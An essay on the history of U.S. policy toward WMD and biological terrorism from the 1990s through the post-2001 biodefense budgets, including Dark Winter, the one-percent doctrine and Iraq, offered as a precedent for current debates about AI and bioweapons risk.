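# WMD Terrorism after 2001, the Threat-Inflation Critique, and What the Precedent Says about AI and Bioweapons

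## Terrorism with weapons of mass destruction as a policy concern before September 2001

Terrorism with weapons of mass destruction is an attack by a non-state group or individual using a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon. American officials began to treat it as a leading danger in the mid-1990s. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 they ranked it first, and it formed part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003. The mass-casualty attacks that many of them forecast have not happened. A similar concern has become prominent since 2023, as artificial intelligence (AI) companies and several governments rank AI help with biological weapons among the technology's worst dangers.

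People now draw opposite lessons from the older record. A contributor to CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, wrote that terrorists after 2001 tried only crude weapons of low lethality, but that AI and synthetic biology will probably let their successors make pathogens. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) reviewed the same history and stressed how rare biological attacks have been, and how much harder it is to gain skill with living organisms than to find information or materials. The disagreement rests on a question that predates AI, which is whether an unlikely danger can rank first because its worst case is terrible.

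### Terms and a small calculation

The historian of science Susan Wright (2006), in *Terrorists and biological weapons*, traced the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD) to the 1940s, when members of the United Nations used it for weapons to be outlawed by treaty. In the 1990s Washington applied it to hostile states and then, without changing it, to terrorists, who usually had neither the money nor the technology to build such weapons on a massive scale. Richard Clarke, who ran counterterrorism policy in Bill Clinton's White House, used it for any chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Specialists also use the abbreviation CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The single label WMD hides enormous differences in what these weapons can do. *Biodefense* is government work to detect, prevent and treat deliberate attacks with disease agents.

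*Expected harm* is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. *Worst-case severity* is the size of the largest plausible loss, whatever its probability. In a hypothetical case, a deliberate epidemic that would kill one million people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and an industrial accident that would kill 2,000 has an even chance. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year from the epidemic and 1,000 from the accident. A planner who ranks dangers by expected harm would therefore address the accident first, while one who ranks them by worst-case severity would start with the epidemic, which would kill 500 times as many people.

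The ranking by expected harm depends on the estimated probability. If the chance of the epidemic is really 1 in 500 a year, its expected harm is 2,000 deaths a year and it ranks first on both measures. Twenty years without an epidemic would do little to show which probability is right, because that would happen 99.8% of the time at the lower one and 96% of the time at the higher one. Much of the argument about WMD terrorism is about probabilities like this one, which nobody can measure directly.

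*Threat inflation* is concern about a danger that exceeds, in scope or urgency, what a disinterested reading of the evidence supports. It need not involve lying. It is judged against the evidence available at the time, so the absence of a catastrophe does not prove inflation. A forecaster may read the evidence fairly, expect an attack, and turn out wrong. A government may think an attack unlikely and still reasonably buy vaccine as insurance. Sherman (2007) came close to this reasoning in *Avoiding the Plague*, a study for a defence-budget institute. He wrote that some people had overstated how easily terrorists could use biological weapons, but that planners should prudently assume some group would manage it. Showing inflation requires examining how people handled what they knew, including whether they dropped qualifiers or answered a question about how likely an attack was by describing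 how bad it would be.

### From the Tokyo subway to the Clinton programmes

For most of Clinton's first term, Wright found, the government treated terrorism as a second- or third-tier problem, and specialists expected terrorists to use bombs and guns. Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, had summed up the prevailing view: "Terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead." A few government officials and advisers disagreed. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in biology who advised the Pentagon, had been asking since 1990 what would happen if someone used germs on an American city. Frank Young, who ran emergency preparedness at the Public Health Service, staged a mock anthrax attack on a subway in November 1993 and concluded that the country's civil defences were woefully inadequate. They could also cite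 a 1993 estimate by the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice, that an aircraft spreading 100 kilograms of anthrax on a clear, calm night could kill between one and three million people. The estimate assumed a highly efficient release, and the study concerned weapons programmes run by states. Neither the warnings nor the estimate changed policy or funding before 1995.

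In March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had also tried to use anthrax, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and sickening about a thousand. Paul Pillar, a senior CIA counterterrorism official at the time, recalled that interest in chemical and biological terrorism "just ballooned" afterwards. A month later, antigovernment extremists killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with an ordinary truck bomb. The White House took the two attacks together as evidence that the next one could be far worse, although the higher death toll in Oklahoma City could also have supported the older view that bombs were the main threat.

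That June, Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 39, a secret order on counterterrorism that Clarke and his staff had drafted. It assigned the Public Health Service to plan the medical response to a major attack. Clarke also included a clause saying the country had no higher priority than the ability to detect, prevent and manage terrorist use of nuclear, biological or chemical materials. By his own account, nobody objected, though some colleagues found the language odd. This priority became official before anyone had supported it with an estimate of how likely such terrorism was.

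In July, William Patrick, a former head of product development in the American biological weapons programme, told a meeting of some 400 officials that only the time and place of a germ attack remained in question. The phrase "not if but when" caught on. *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000), a sceptical essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, recounts that Senate staff used it in March 1996 and that Defense Secretary William Cohen used it too. The prediction is convenient because an attack would confirm it, while a year without one would not disprove it.

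Senator Sam Nunn held hearings on the Aum Shinrikyo cult in 1995 and 1996. He asked his staff how well the government could respond to a WMD attack, not how likely one was. With Richard Lugar and Pete Domenici, he then attached a domestic preparedness programme to the defence bill for fiscal 1997. Congress authorized $42.6 million: $16.4 million to train state and local first responders, $6.6 million for local medical teams, $9.8 million for a national rapid-response team and $9.8 million to test how all levels of government would cope. John Sopko, Nunn's aide, recalled that "we could hardly get a dime". The sum was under one percent of the $6.7 billion Congress approved for all anti-terrorism work that year, and the training would also help fire crews respond to chemical spills. On its own, the programme looks much more like precaution than threat inflation.

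On 16 November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on national television and claimed that the same volume of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. He left out the weather and the difficulty of turning anthrax into a usable powder and dispersing it. Wright judges that he wildly overestimated the effect, even under conditions that favored the attacker. This episode fits the definition of threat inflation better than any other of the decade. In the same month Richard Preston published *The Cobra Event*, a thriller about an engineered virus in New York. Patrick had advised him on the book, as had Richard Danzig, the under secretary of the Navy and another early believer in the threat. The novel went to the top of Clinton's reading list.

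American warnings about bioterrorism also reached Al Qaeda. In April 1999 its second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote to a deputy that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemy kept repeating how easy they were to make. Leitenberg's *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism* blames the overheated American discussion for provoking the group's efforts, which failed. One message is weak evidence for this claim, but it does suggest that alarm can interest terrorists in these weapons as well as cost money.

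By then the programme had grown well beyond first responders. In May 1998 Clinton issued a second directive, number 62. According to the Potomac Institute's *Studies for Countering Biological Terrorism*, the two directives together set out who was to detect, defeat, prevent and manage WMD terrorism. In January 1999, with Lederberg at his side, Clinton announced a large expansion of work against bioterrorism. Russo's *Bioterrorism Concerns Heightened* reports that he asked Congress for $1.4 billion to counter chemical and biological attacks. Clarke's *Finding the Right Balance against Bioterror* puts the research money for the Department of Health and Human Services at almost three times that of the previous two years.

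Ashton Carter, John Deutch and Philip Zelikow made the argument that went with these sums in "Catastrophic Terrorism", an essay *Foreign Affairs* published in late 1998. Carter had been an assistant secretary of defense, Deutch the director of the CIA, and Zelikow a member of the National Security Council staff. They asked readers to suppose that the bomb under the World Trade Center in 1993 had been nuclear, or had spread a deadly pathogen. They argued that such an event would split American history into a before and an after, as Pearl Harbor had, and that a frightened government might respond with surveillance, detentions and other curbs on liberty. The government should therefore reorganize its intelligence and emergency services before such an attack. The argument rightly counts the country's reaction as part of the loss. But it starts from the size of the loss, and would be much the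 same whether the yearly chance of an attack were 1 in 500 or 1 in 10,000.

Also in 1998, D. A. Henderson, the physician who had led the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded the Center for Civilian Biodefense Studies at Johns Hopkins University. The center gave an academic base to physicians who worried about germ attacks on civilians and could describe in detail how an epidemic would unfold in hospitals. *Smallpox* (O'Toole 1999) follows an invented outbreak in which an emergency room sends young patients home with what looks like influenza, and one returns with a rash that the doctors take for chickenpox.

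### What the sceptics asked for

Few sceptics claimed that an attack was impossible. At a Washington conference in April 1996, Jenkins described two camps, one that expected every conceivable horror and one that expected nothing because nothing had happened yet. He thought the Tokyo attack had discredited the second camp without vindicating the first. Someone might well obtain a small quantity of a dangerous agent, but manufacturing, storing and spreading large quantities was difficult and dangerous. Robert Kupperman, who had helped to advise Congress on these dangers, had conceded in 1995 that he and a number of other analysts had probably overstated the likelihood of WMD terrorism.

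The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined counterterrorism spending in two reports in late 1997, the first published two months before Cohen picked up his bag of sugar. It found more than forty agencies working on terrorism and no reliable way to track what they spent. Nobody had set government-wide priorities, and the requests for money were not based on a sound assessment of threat and risk. The GAO also reported the intelligence agencies' view that terrorists were less likely to use chemical and biological materials than bombs, because such materials are harder to turn into weapons and give unpredictable results.

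Calls for a threat assessment came from several sources. Zilinskas (1999), in *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, told a House subcommittee to begin by trying to understand the threat. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, wanted a strategy based on an accurate assessment. According to Leitenberg, an arms control specialist who had testified at Nunn's hearings, the government had still not carried out a comprehensive one by the early 2000s. He distinguishes threat assessments, which identify who wants to carry out an attack and is able to, from vulnerability assessments, which estimate what an attack would do to a city. Officials often conflated the two.

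In "An Unlikely Threat", published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in the summer of 1999, Jonathan Tucker and Amy Sands of the Monterey Institute of International Studies reviewed past incidents involving chemical and biological materials. They found very few that had caused serious casualties and argued that planners were relying on worst-case scenarios instead of this record. Wright cites a tally of 269 claimed cases involving biological agents in the twentieth century. Of these, 27 were substantiated cases of terrorist interest, five went as far as use or attempted use, and one harmed anybody: the Rajneeshee cult's poisoning of salad bars in Oregon, in which no one died. Such a count is informative about small attacks but less so about the chance of a first very large one, for which the sceptics had to rely on their technical argument.

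### Dark Winter

On 22 and 23 June 2001 the Hopkins center and three other institutes ran a smallpox exercise called Dark Winter at Andrews Air Force Base outside Washington. Twelve current and former senior officials played the National Security Council. Nunn played the President, David Gergen played the national security adviser, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Tara O'Toole developed the scenario and briefed the players on the epidemic. The full script, *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), shows what the players learned and when.

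The scenario opens on 9 December 2002. Iraqi troops are massing near Kuwait, and doctors in Oklahoma City have confirmed 20 cases of smallpox, a disease that no longer exists in nature. Another 30 cases are suspected in Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania. Investigators later trace the outbreak to releases in three shopping malls. The country has 12 million doses of vaccine, and about 80% of the population is susceptible. The players must choose whether to vaccinate only patients' contacts and key workers or to vaccinate whole cities.

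By the second session, set six days later, there are 2,000 cases in 15 states and 300 dead, only 1.25 million doses of vaccine remain, and hospitals are turning people away. The governor of Texas closes the border with Oklahoma. In the last session, set on 22 December, there are 16,000 cases in 25 states and 1,000 deaths, 200 of them caused by the vaccine, and no vaccine is left. In the script the virus has also reached ten other countries, though the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002) gives the number as fifteen. O'Toole then showed the players a projection for the weeks before new vaccine could have much effect.

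| Generation of cases | Ends | Total cases | Total deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17 December | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 3 January | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 20 January | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 6 February | 3 million | 1 million |

The script calls these numbers "highly speculative". They grow tenfold each generation, as if each patient infected about ten others and nothing slowed the spread. The players heard that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 people, and that low immunity and modern travel would help the virus spread.

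Scientific American reported that this infection rate was the most contentious part of the scenario and did not match what epidemiologists had seen in the field. People with smallpox fall ill before they are fully infectious, so most are in bed by the time they can pass it on. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999), smallpox had therefore spread mainly to close family members outside the regions where it was endemic, even where many people were unvaccinated. The players' briefing slides noted that infection usually requires close contact and that isolation and vaccination can stop it.

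The choice of transmission rate matters because it compounds. If each of the same 3,000 patients infected three others, and the rate held, the fourth generation would have 81,000 new cases and perhaps 27,000 deaths. In another smallpox exercise, described by the Center for Health Security (2022), as the Hopkins center is now called, each first-generation patient infects three people, but each second-generation patient infects only a quarter of a person on average. There, 3,000 cases would lead to 9,000, then to 2,250, and the outbreak would die out. In defence of Dark Winter, the vaccine in its scenario had run out, and Weiss, Weiss and colleagues (2004), in *Rethinking Smallpox*, still thought that policymakers had not adequately considered a competent attack with an aerosol or an engineered virus. A rate of ten may be arguable for the first generation, before anyone recognizes the disease,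 but it is much harder to defend for the third, when doctors across the country would be looking for the rash.

The organizers' conclusions were mostly about preparation. CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response*, a summary of their published analysis, lists shortages of vaccine and hospital capacity, conflict between federal and state authorities, and leaders who knew little about the likely consequences of such an attack. Most of these conclusions hold at any plausible transmission rate, since 12 million doses was a small stock for some 280 million people. Nunn told a House hearing a month later that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency", a remark the organizers quote on the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* page.

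The exercise could not show how likely an attack was, because it began with the virus already released. The script is cautious on this point. According to one memo, a well-funded terrorist group with a former Soviet weapons scientist and a culture of the virus could mount the attack. In a later memo, the fictional FBI concludes that producing such a weapon would far exceed the technical capabilities of any known terrorist organization, and that a state must have sponsored it. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld later referred to the scenario several times.

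### How the link took hold

By the end of the Clinton years, the claim that terrorists with biological weapons posed a huge threat was widely accepted in Washington. Drawing on government documents, memoirs, press coverage and interviews with nine participants, Wright concludes that a small, well-placed group established the link between terrorism and biological weapons despite informed dissent that officials never resolved. The group cited the Tokyo attack as proof that terrorists had crossed a threshold. Lederberg's argument that the same research would defend against both deliberate and natural epidemics, so the country could pay for both defences at once, had wide appeal. Press coverage of the warnings almost entirely missed the debate.

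Wright is not neutral. She objects to what she calls the militarization of biology, and she wrote after inspectors had failed to find Iraq's supposed weapons. Lederberg's ties to the biotechnology industry do not make him wrong about germs, and disease surveillance does serve both purposes. Her best evidence is what the advocates left out. One contributor to a 1997 special issue of the *Journal of the American Medical Association* warned that terrorists could cause hundreds of thousands or even millions of casualties, and cited as support the 1993 congressional study, which was about states. The issue's commentaries did not address the objections that Jenkins and Leitenberg had already made publicly.

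Her history also bears on the current alarm about AI, which the CTC Sentinel contributor trusts partly because it comes from industry leaders rather than politicians. In the 1990s, too, some of the most persuasive warnings came from technical experts, and politicians followed.

Jenkins had given two main reasons for doubt. Terrorists did not usually want mass casualties, which would alienate their supporters, and those who did would find chemical and biological weapons very hard to make and spread. On 11 September 2001 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people with airliners. Wright grants that the attacks undermined the first reason, but the technical obstacles had not changed.

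## The anthrax letters and the one-percent doctrine, autumn 2001

Jenkins's technical doubt lost its political force within a few weeks of September 11. In October 2001 Americans learned that someone had posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and members of Congress. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The letters included the phrases "Death to America", "Death to Israel" and "Allah is great". Peter Bergen, a journalist who has written about Al Qaeda for decades, argues in CTC Sentinel that the letters greatly influenced President George W. Bush and his war cabinet because they seemed to show terrorists already using WMD inside the United States. Vice President Dick Cheney began travelling with a full biohazard suit.

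The public was already frightened when the letters arrived. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, quotes a *New York Times* report of 2 October, before the first anthrax case became public. The report described people giving up air travel, buying gas masks and rushing to fill prescriptions for Cipro, an antibiotic that most experts considered unnecessary as a defence against anthrax.

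Officials had good reason that October to suspect foreign terrorists, since an unknown person had killed with anthrax powder and had used words that pointed to Al Qaeda. Even so, the letters were little evidence for or against Jenkins's doubt, because an envelope exposes the people who handle it or work near it, and planners feared a cloud of spores over a city. Years after the administration had made its largest decisions, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an American biodefense scientist, which made the letters poor evidence of what a foreign group could do.

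### The briefing in the Situation Room

The CIA meanwhile discovered that Osama bin Laden had met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, in Afghanistan shortly before September 11. Pakistan had dismissed Mahmood from its nuclear programme in 1999 over his militant views. He had helped found the group Umma Tameer-e-Nau, and a Libyan informant told the CIA that the group had also offered Libya help with nuclear weapons. According to Bergen, bin Laden claimed at the meeting to have fissile material, and Mahmood showed him a sketch of how to build a bomb. Bergen thinks the claim was almost certainly false and that Al Qaeda had probably bought radioactive waste. Building a weapon would also have taken far more than a sketch. The meeting showed, however, that Al Qaeda's leaders wanted a bomb and knew sympathetic scientists.

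George Tenet, the CIA's director, took al-Qaeda's nuclear ambition very seriously. In his memoir, quoted in Dawn's *Al Qaeda desperate to acquire N-bomb*, he wrote that the group's leaders understood that a mushroom cloud would "make history". Bush asked the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, whether Russia could account for all its nuclear material. According to The Washington Times (2007) summary of Tenet's account, Putin chose his words carefully and could not vouch for everything.

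In November 2001 Tenet briefed Cheney and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, on the Mahmood meeting. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney responded that the country had to find a new way to deal with a "low-probability, high-impact event". If there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping Al Qaeda build or develop a nuclear weapon, he said, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response." He added that the matter was not about analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence.

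These words come from Suskind's reporting of a closed meeting, not from a published transcript. A reviewer in The Christian Science Monitor's *Has life in America gotten any safer since 9/11?* accepted that Suskind had high-level sources but complained of too many re-created conversations. The quotation is also narrower than the doctrine named after it, because Cheney was speaking about Pakistani scientists and a nuclear weapon. The general version, to act as if "the unimaginable" were certain whenever its chance is 1%, is Suskind's own wording, which he read aloud in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. He told The American Prospect that the rule guided US policy for years and made mere suspicion the standard for using American power. That is his interpretation of many decisions. Washington Monthly's largely favourable review, *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), pointed out that the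 administration had obviously not treated every 1% threat as certain.

### What the rule does to a budget

In its general form, the one-percent doctrine holds that a government should respond to a catastrophe that is at least 1% likely as if it were certain. Under expected-harm reasoning, a less likely catastrophe justifies a smaller response.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of an attack that would cost $1 trillion, counting lives and damage together. The expected loss is 0.01 × $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so a measure that removed the risk entirely would be worth up to that much, and one that halved it would be worth up to $5 billion. If the government treated the attack as certain, it would value the first measure at up to $1 trillion, a hundred times as much.

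| Chance of a $1 trillion loss | Most worth paying to remove it, by expected harm | Most worth paying under the doctrine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9% | $9 billion | the rule does not apply |
| 1% | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| 50% | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
| 100% | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |

A sensible government might pay somewhat more than the expected loss, as a household does when it insures its home, because a disaster can do damage that money cannot repair. But this does not justify the figures at the bottom of the right-hand column at low probabilities. Spending $999 billion to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion would leave the country $999 billion poorer in 99 cases out of 100 and $1 billion better off in the other.

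Still, acting on a 1% chance is often right. In the example, a $500 million programme that halved the risk would be worth ten times its price. Even in a column critical of Cheney, the mathematician John Allen Paulos (*Who's Counting*, 2006) acknowledges that doctors routinely vaccinate patients against diseases they have much less than a 1% chance of catching. Questioning Mahmood and asking Putin about Russian stockpiles took little effort compared with the enormous loss a bomb could cause, so both steps made sense even if a bomb was unlikely.

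Cheney was also right not to require a preponderance of evidence before acting. A government that waited until an attack was more likely than not would spend nothing to prevent one that had a 49% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, even though the expected loss would be $490 billion.

Suskind's own account includes a threat that officials handled in roughly this way. In early 2003, investigators searching the computer of a suspect arrested in Bahrain found designs for a device to release hydrogen cyanide gas. The CIA built a model, Bush ordered alerts across the government, and American officials pressed Bahrain and Saudi Arabia to keep the suspects in custody. An informant then said that Al Qaeda's second-in-command had called off a planned attack on the New York subway with such devices. Suskind describes officials imagining ten subway cars with 200 people in each, a thousand more people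 trampled, and as many dead as on September 11. The total would be that high only if everyone in the cars died, and the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 12. But a far lower toll would still have justified the alerts and arrests.

### Four objections

Paulos imagines a doctor who follows Cheney's rule. A woman has had a sore throat and fatigue for months, and the doctor puts the chance of cancer at 1% or more. He orders chemotherapy because further tests would take too long. A 1% chance is ample reason for a test, but not for chemotherapy. The one-percent doctrine ignores the harm and expense of a response, so it sets no limit on how far the response can go. It also treats an inquiry, which officials can drop if they find nothing, the same as a war, which they cannot undo.

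The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron took the point further in the London Review of Books in 2008. Many opponents of torture make an exception for the "ticking bomb" case, where a prisoner knows the location of a nuclear device that is about to explode. Such cases are mostly imaginary, because interrogators would have to know that the bomb existed, that the prisoner knew its location, and that they could reach it in time. Under Cheney's rule those doubts no longer matter, because if certainty would justify torture, so would the smallest significant probability. Waldron offers this argument, which applies to anyone who accepts the exception, as a reason to refuse the hypothetical altogether.

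Such a rule also fails when there are many threats. Suppose that officials face 100 unrelated dangers, each with a 1% chance of costing $1 trillion. There is about a 63% chance that at least one will happen, so ignoring them all would be reckless. The combined expected loss is $1 trillion, and a government could divide spending up to that amount according to where it reduces risk most. Treating all 100 as certain would justify spending up to $100 trillion, more than nine times what the American economy produced in 2001. It would also give officials no way to choose among the dangers, because the doctrine discards the probabilities needed to rank them. Paulos thought people could misjudge a huge number of threats as having a probability above 1%. Waldron's example is American officials' belief that Al Qaeda was hiding the coordinates of landmarks inside digital images. Soldiers flooded Grand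 Central Station at various times in 2003, but the belief turned out to have almost no basis.

The response to a threat can also cause harm. Sunstein calls such harms "substitute risks" in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), the book Waldron was reviewing. According to City Journal, he observes that a strict reading of the doctrine seems to require closing America's borders, since a cargo ship might carry a nuclear weapon. Closing them could kill thousands of people by deepening poverty abroad. A long war meant to prevent another September 11 could likewise create more terrorists. Expected-harm reasoning can subtract these losses from the benefit of acting. The one-percent doctrine treats the threat as certain and leaves out the dangers of acting, some of which may be far more likely than 1%.

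The philosopher Chris Bertram (2008), in *The one per cent doctrine*, objected that officials applied the rule selectively. He argued that even the most determined denialist must put the chance of human-caused global warming above one in a hundred, yet the American government did not treat it as certain. A defender could reply that terrorists act within months and climate change over decades, but the doctrine as Suskind states it sets no time limit. The inconsistency suggests that something besides probability and severity, such as the kind of enemy or the appeal of a particular remedy, decided when officials invoked the rule. It does not show that they should have applied the rule to climate change, where it would have had the same faults.

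### Probability neglect

Four years before Suskind's book appeared, Sunstein had described a habit of mind that makes such a rule attractive: *probability neglect*, or attending to how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how likely it is. His main evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a short, painful electric shock. For the penalty, the median offer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, the probability made far less difference. Sunstein concluded that strong emotion leads people to disregard likelihood.

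People also tend to sort dangers into safe and unsafe. In insurance experiments, many participants paid little or nothing when the probability of a loss was below some threshold, and far more than the expected loss when it was above it. Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices, and Sunstein expected real markets to dampen the effect. The one-percent doctrine similarly treats a threat as a certainty once its probability reaches a low threshold. But the theory may not describe a vice president with analysts at his disposal. By Suskind's account, Cheney had noticed that the probability was low and proposed to set it aside deliberately. Sunstein's theory better explains why a frightened public would accept that proposal. *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2003) adds that terrorists exploit people's neglect of probability, producing fear that can greatly exceed the harm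 discounted by its likelihood.

### The case for precaution

The best defence of Cheney starts from how hard it was to know that the chance was 1%. Economists speak of *risk* when people can assign probabilities and of *uncertainty* when they cannot. Sunstein criticises the doctrine but allows that under uncertainty people might do well to follow the maximin principle, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* he also supports precaution because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and because politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later.

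Officials in November 2001 had particular reason to distrust a low estimate of a threat's probability, because they had discounted the CIA's warnings of a large attack that spring and summer. Bergen recalls the economist Thomas Schelling's remark, in a preface to a book on Pearl Harbor, that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable." An adviser who had just made that mistake might reasonably want a rule that did not depend on his own sense of what was likely.

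Uncertainty about a probability can justify much more spending. If analysts think the chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the average is just over 5%, and the ceiling in the earlier example rises from $10 billion to about $50 billion, still a twentieth of what the doctrine would allow. When analysts can give no numbers, maximin requires them to compare the worst case of doing nothing with the worst case of each response, including a failed occupation or a regional war. Cheney's reported words leave out the worst cases of responding. The defence therefore supports insurance, intelligence work and a readiness to act on incomplete evidence much more strongly than it supports an invasion.

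### Iraq

Some officials already wanted to attack Iraq before the anthrax scare and the one-percent doctrine. On the afternoon of September 11, according to Frontline's *Dark Side*, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld dictated a note about whether to hit Saddam Hussein at the same time as bin Laden. Later that month his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, argued for including Iraq in the first response. Bush's advisers voted four to none against it, with Rumsfeld abstaining. In his memoir, quoted in The New York Review of Books, Tenet wrote of the discussion, "I recall no mention of WMD."

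WMD were at the centre of the administration's public case for war. NPR's *Tenet Retraces the Path to War in Iraq* (2007) recalls that Bush, Cheney and Rice said the evidence had made the threat clear. They did not ask the public to go to war over a 1% chance. Tenet wrote, as RFE/RL (2007) reported, that there was never a serious debate about whether Iraq was an imminent threat, or a significant discussion of containing it without an invasion. He doubted that WMD were even the main cause of the war and, in a passage quoted in The Nation's *Tenet’s Treachery*, called them the "public face" put on it. Tenet had a reputation to defend, since his agency had supplied much of the mistaken intelligence.

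Commentators have inferred the link between the doctrine and the invasion of Iraq, and they disagree about what it was. According to Commonweal, Suskind argued that the administration invaded to show that it would enforce its new rules. Waldron also thought the real aim was to teach the world a lesson, and that some officials lied about being convinced. He thought others sincerely believed that Iraq might have such weapons, but that few of them would have put the chance as low as 1% and they might have said one in three or one in five.

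At those odds officials hardly needed a special rule to take Iraq seriously. But an attack on an American city required several further steps beyond Iraq having weapons. Suppose, for illustration, a 1 in 3 chance that Iraq had usable weapons, a 1 in 20 chance that it would then give one to terrorists, and a 1 in 10 chance that they would succeed in using it. The chance of all three is 1 in 600, or about 0.17%. With a $1 trillion loss, the expected harm would be about $1.7 billion. Different guesses would give a different answer, and a government deciding on war should have argued about them. Talk of treating possibilities as certainties made it easier to skip those steps, whether or not any official was consciously applying Cheney's rule.

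Iraq turned out to have no such weapons. Bergen estimates that the invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. The war also helped to create the alliance it was meant to prevent, by bringing former officials of Saddam's regime together with Al Qaeda in Iraq, which set off crude chlorine bombs from late 2006. Waldron added that the occupation left the United States unable to use force elsewhere in support of the doctrine. How far the doctrine is to blame for all this depends on whether the invasion would have happened without it. Rumsfeld's note suggests that the wish to remove Saddam came first, and that fear of WMD made it much easier to act on.

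## Where the money went after 2001

The same fear increased federal spending at home. Sherman put homeland security spending at about $58 billion in fiscal 2007, compared with a White House estimate of under $20 billion for the last budget before the attacks. Most of the money went to airports, borders and guarding buildings. Sherman also counted about $8 billion for defence against biological weapons in 2007, equal to about a seventh of the homeland security figure, although part of it protected soldiers.

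### Counting the biodefense budget

The government keeps no official total of this spending. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, pointed out that neither the White House budget office nor Congress tracks it as a whole. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018), each department requests its share separately. The usable spending series come from outside analysts who went through agency budgets.

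The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) includes military work. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, counted only programmes that help protect civilians. They included programmes that had biodefense as one of several goals, but left out money meant only for pandemic influenza.

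| Fiscal year | Defence against biological weapons, military included ($ million) | Civilian biodefense ($ million) | Civilian programmes against deliberate attack only ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 1,327 | – | – |
| 2002 | 4,970 | – | – |
| 2003 | 5,604 | – | – |
| 2004 | 7,206 | – | – |
| 2005 | 9,509 | – | – |
| *2001–2005 together* | *28,616* | *24,373* | *6,355* |
| 2006 | 6,722 | 5,840 | 671 |
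| 2007 | 6,228 | 5,486 | 646 |
| 2008 | 6,459 | 5,455 | 615 |
| 2009 | 8,973 | 8,176 | 2,783 |
| 2010 | – | 5,654 | 435 |
| 2011 | – | 5,734 | 558 |
| 2012 | – | 5,560 | 478 |
| 2013 | – | 5,857 | 517 |
| 2014 | – | 6,693 | 835 |

The figures for 2007 to 2009 that include military funding come from the center's update, *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense* (2008). Its 2009 figure and Sell and Watson's 2014 figure are budget requests, not money spent.

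Civilian biodefense funding nearly quadrupled from 2001 to 2002. The share going to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rose from $324 million to almost $3 billion. The peaks in 2005 and 2009 mostly reflect the timing of appropriations, because Congress set aside ten years of money for Project BioShield in three instalments. Without BioShield, funding stayed between about $5.5 billion and $6 billion a year from 2006 to 2013. This was a small decline after inflation, but the 2002 increase had become permanent.

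Figures for any one year are uncertain. Sherman's $8 billion for 2007 is based on the president's request and an earlier edition of the center's count, and the center later put that year's total at $6.2 billion.

Of the $78.8 billion total for 2001 to 2014, Sell and Watson assigned $13.9 billion, or 18%, to programmes whose only purpose was to deal with deliberate attacks on civilians. Without BioShield the share falls to 11%. These figures weaken the common view that the budget was devoted to defence against exotic weapons. But 18% is a minimum, because Sell and Watson classified whole programmes rather than individual dollars. They counted as multi-purpose all $17.2 billion for biodefense research at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), although some of it paid for work on anthrax and smallpox. They did the same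 with $7 billion for the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of drugs and vaccines. The grants with the clearest wider use went to state and local health departments ($10.3 billion) and hospitals (about $5.2 billion).

Very little went to keeping pathogens and expertise away from terrorists. Sherman counted $146 million for this in 2007, less than 2% of the total, and thought tens of millions more a year could bring enormous benefits.

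### Project BioShield

*Chemical or Biological Terrorist Attacks* recounts that in January 2003 Bush asked Congress for $6 billion for vaccines and treatments against biological and chemical weapons. Drug companies had little reason to develop these products, since almost nobody outside the armed forces would buy an anthrax vaccine. BioShield, which became law in 2004, promised the companies a government buyer. HHS could sign a contract for a product years before regulators licensed it, and would pay mostly on delivery.

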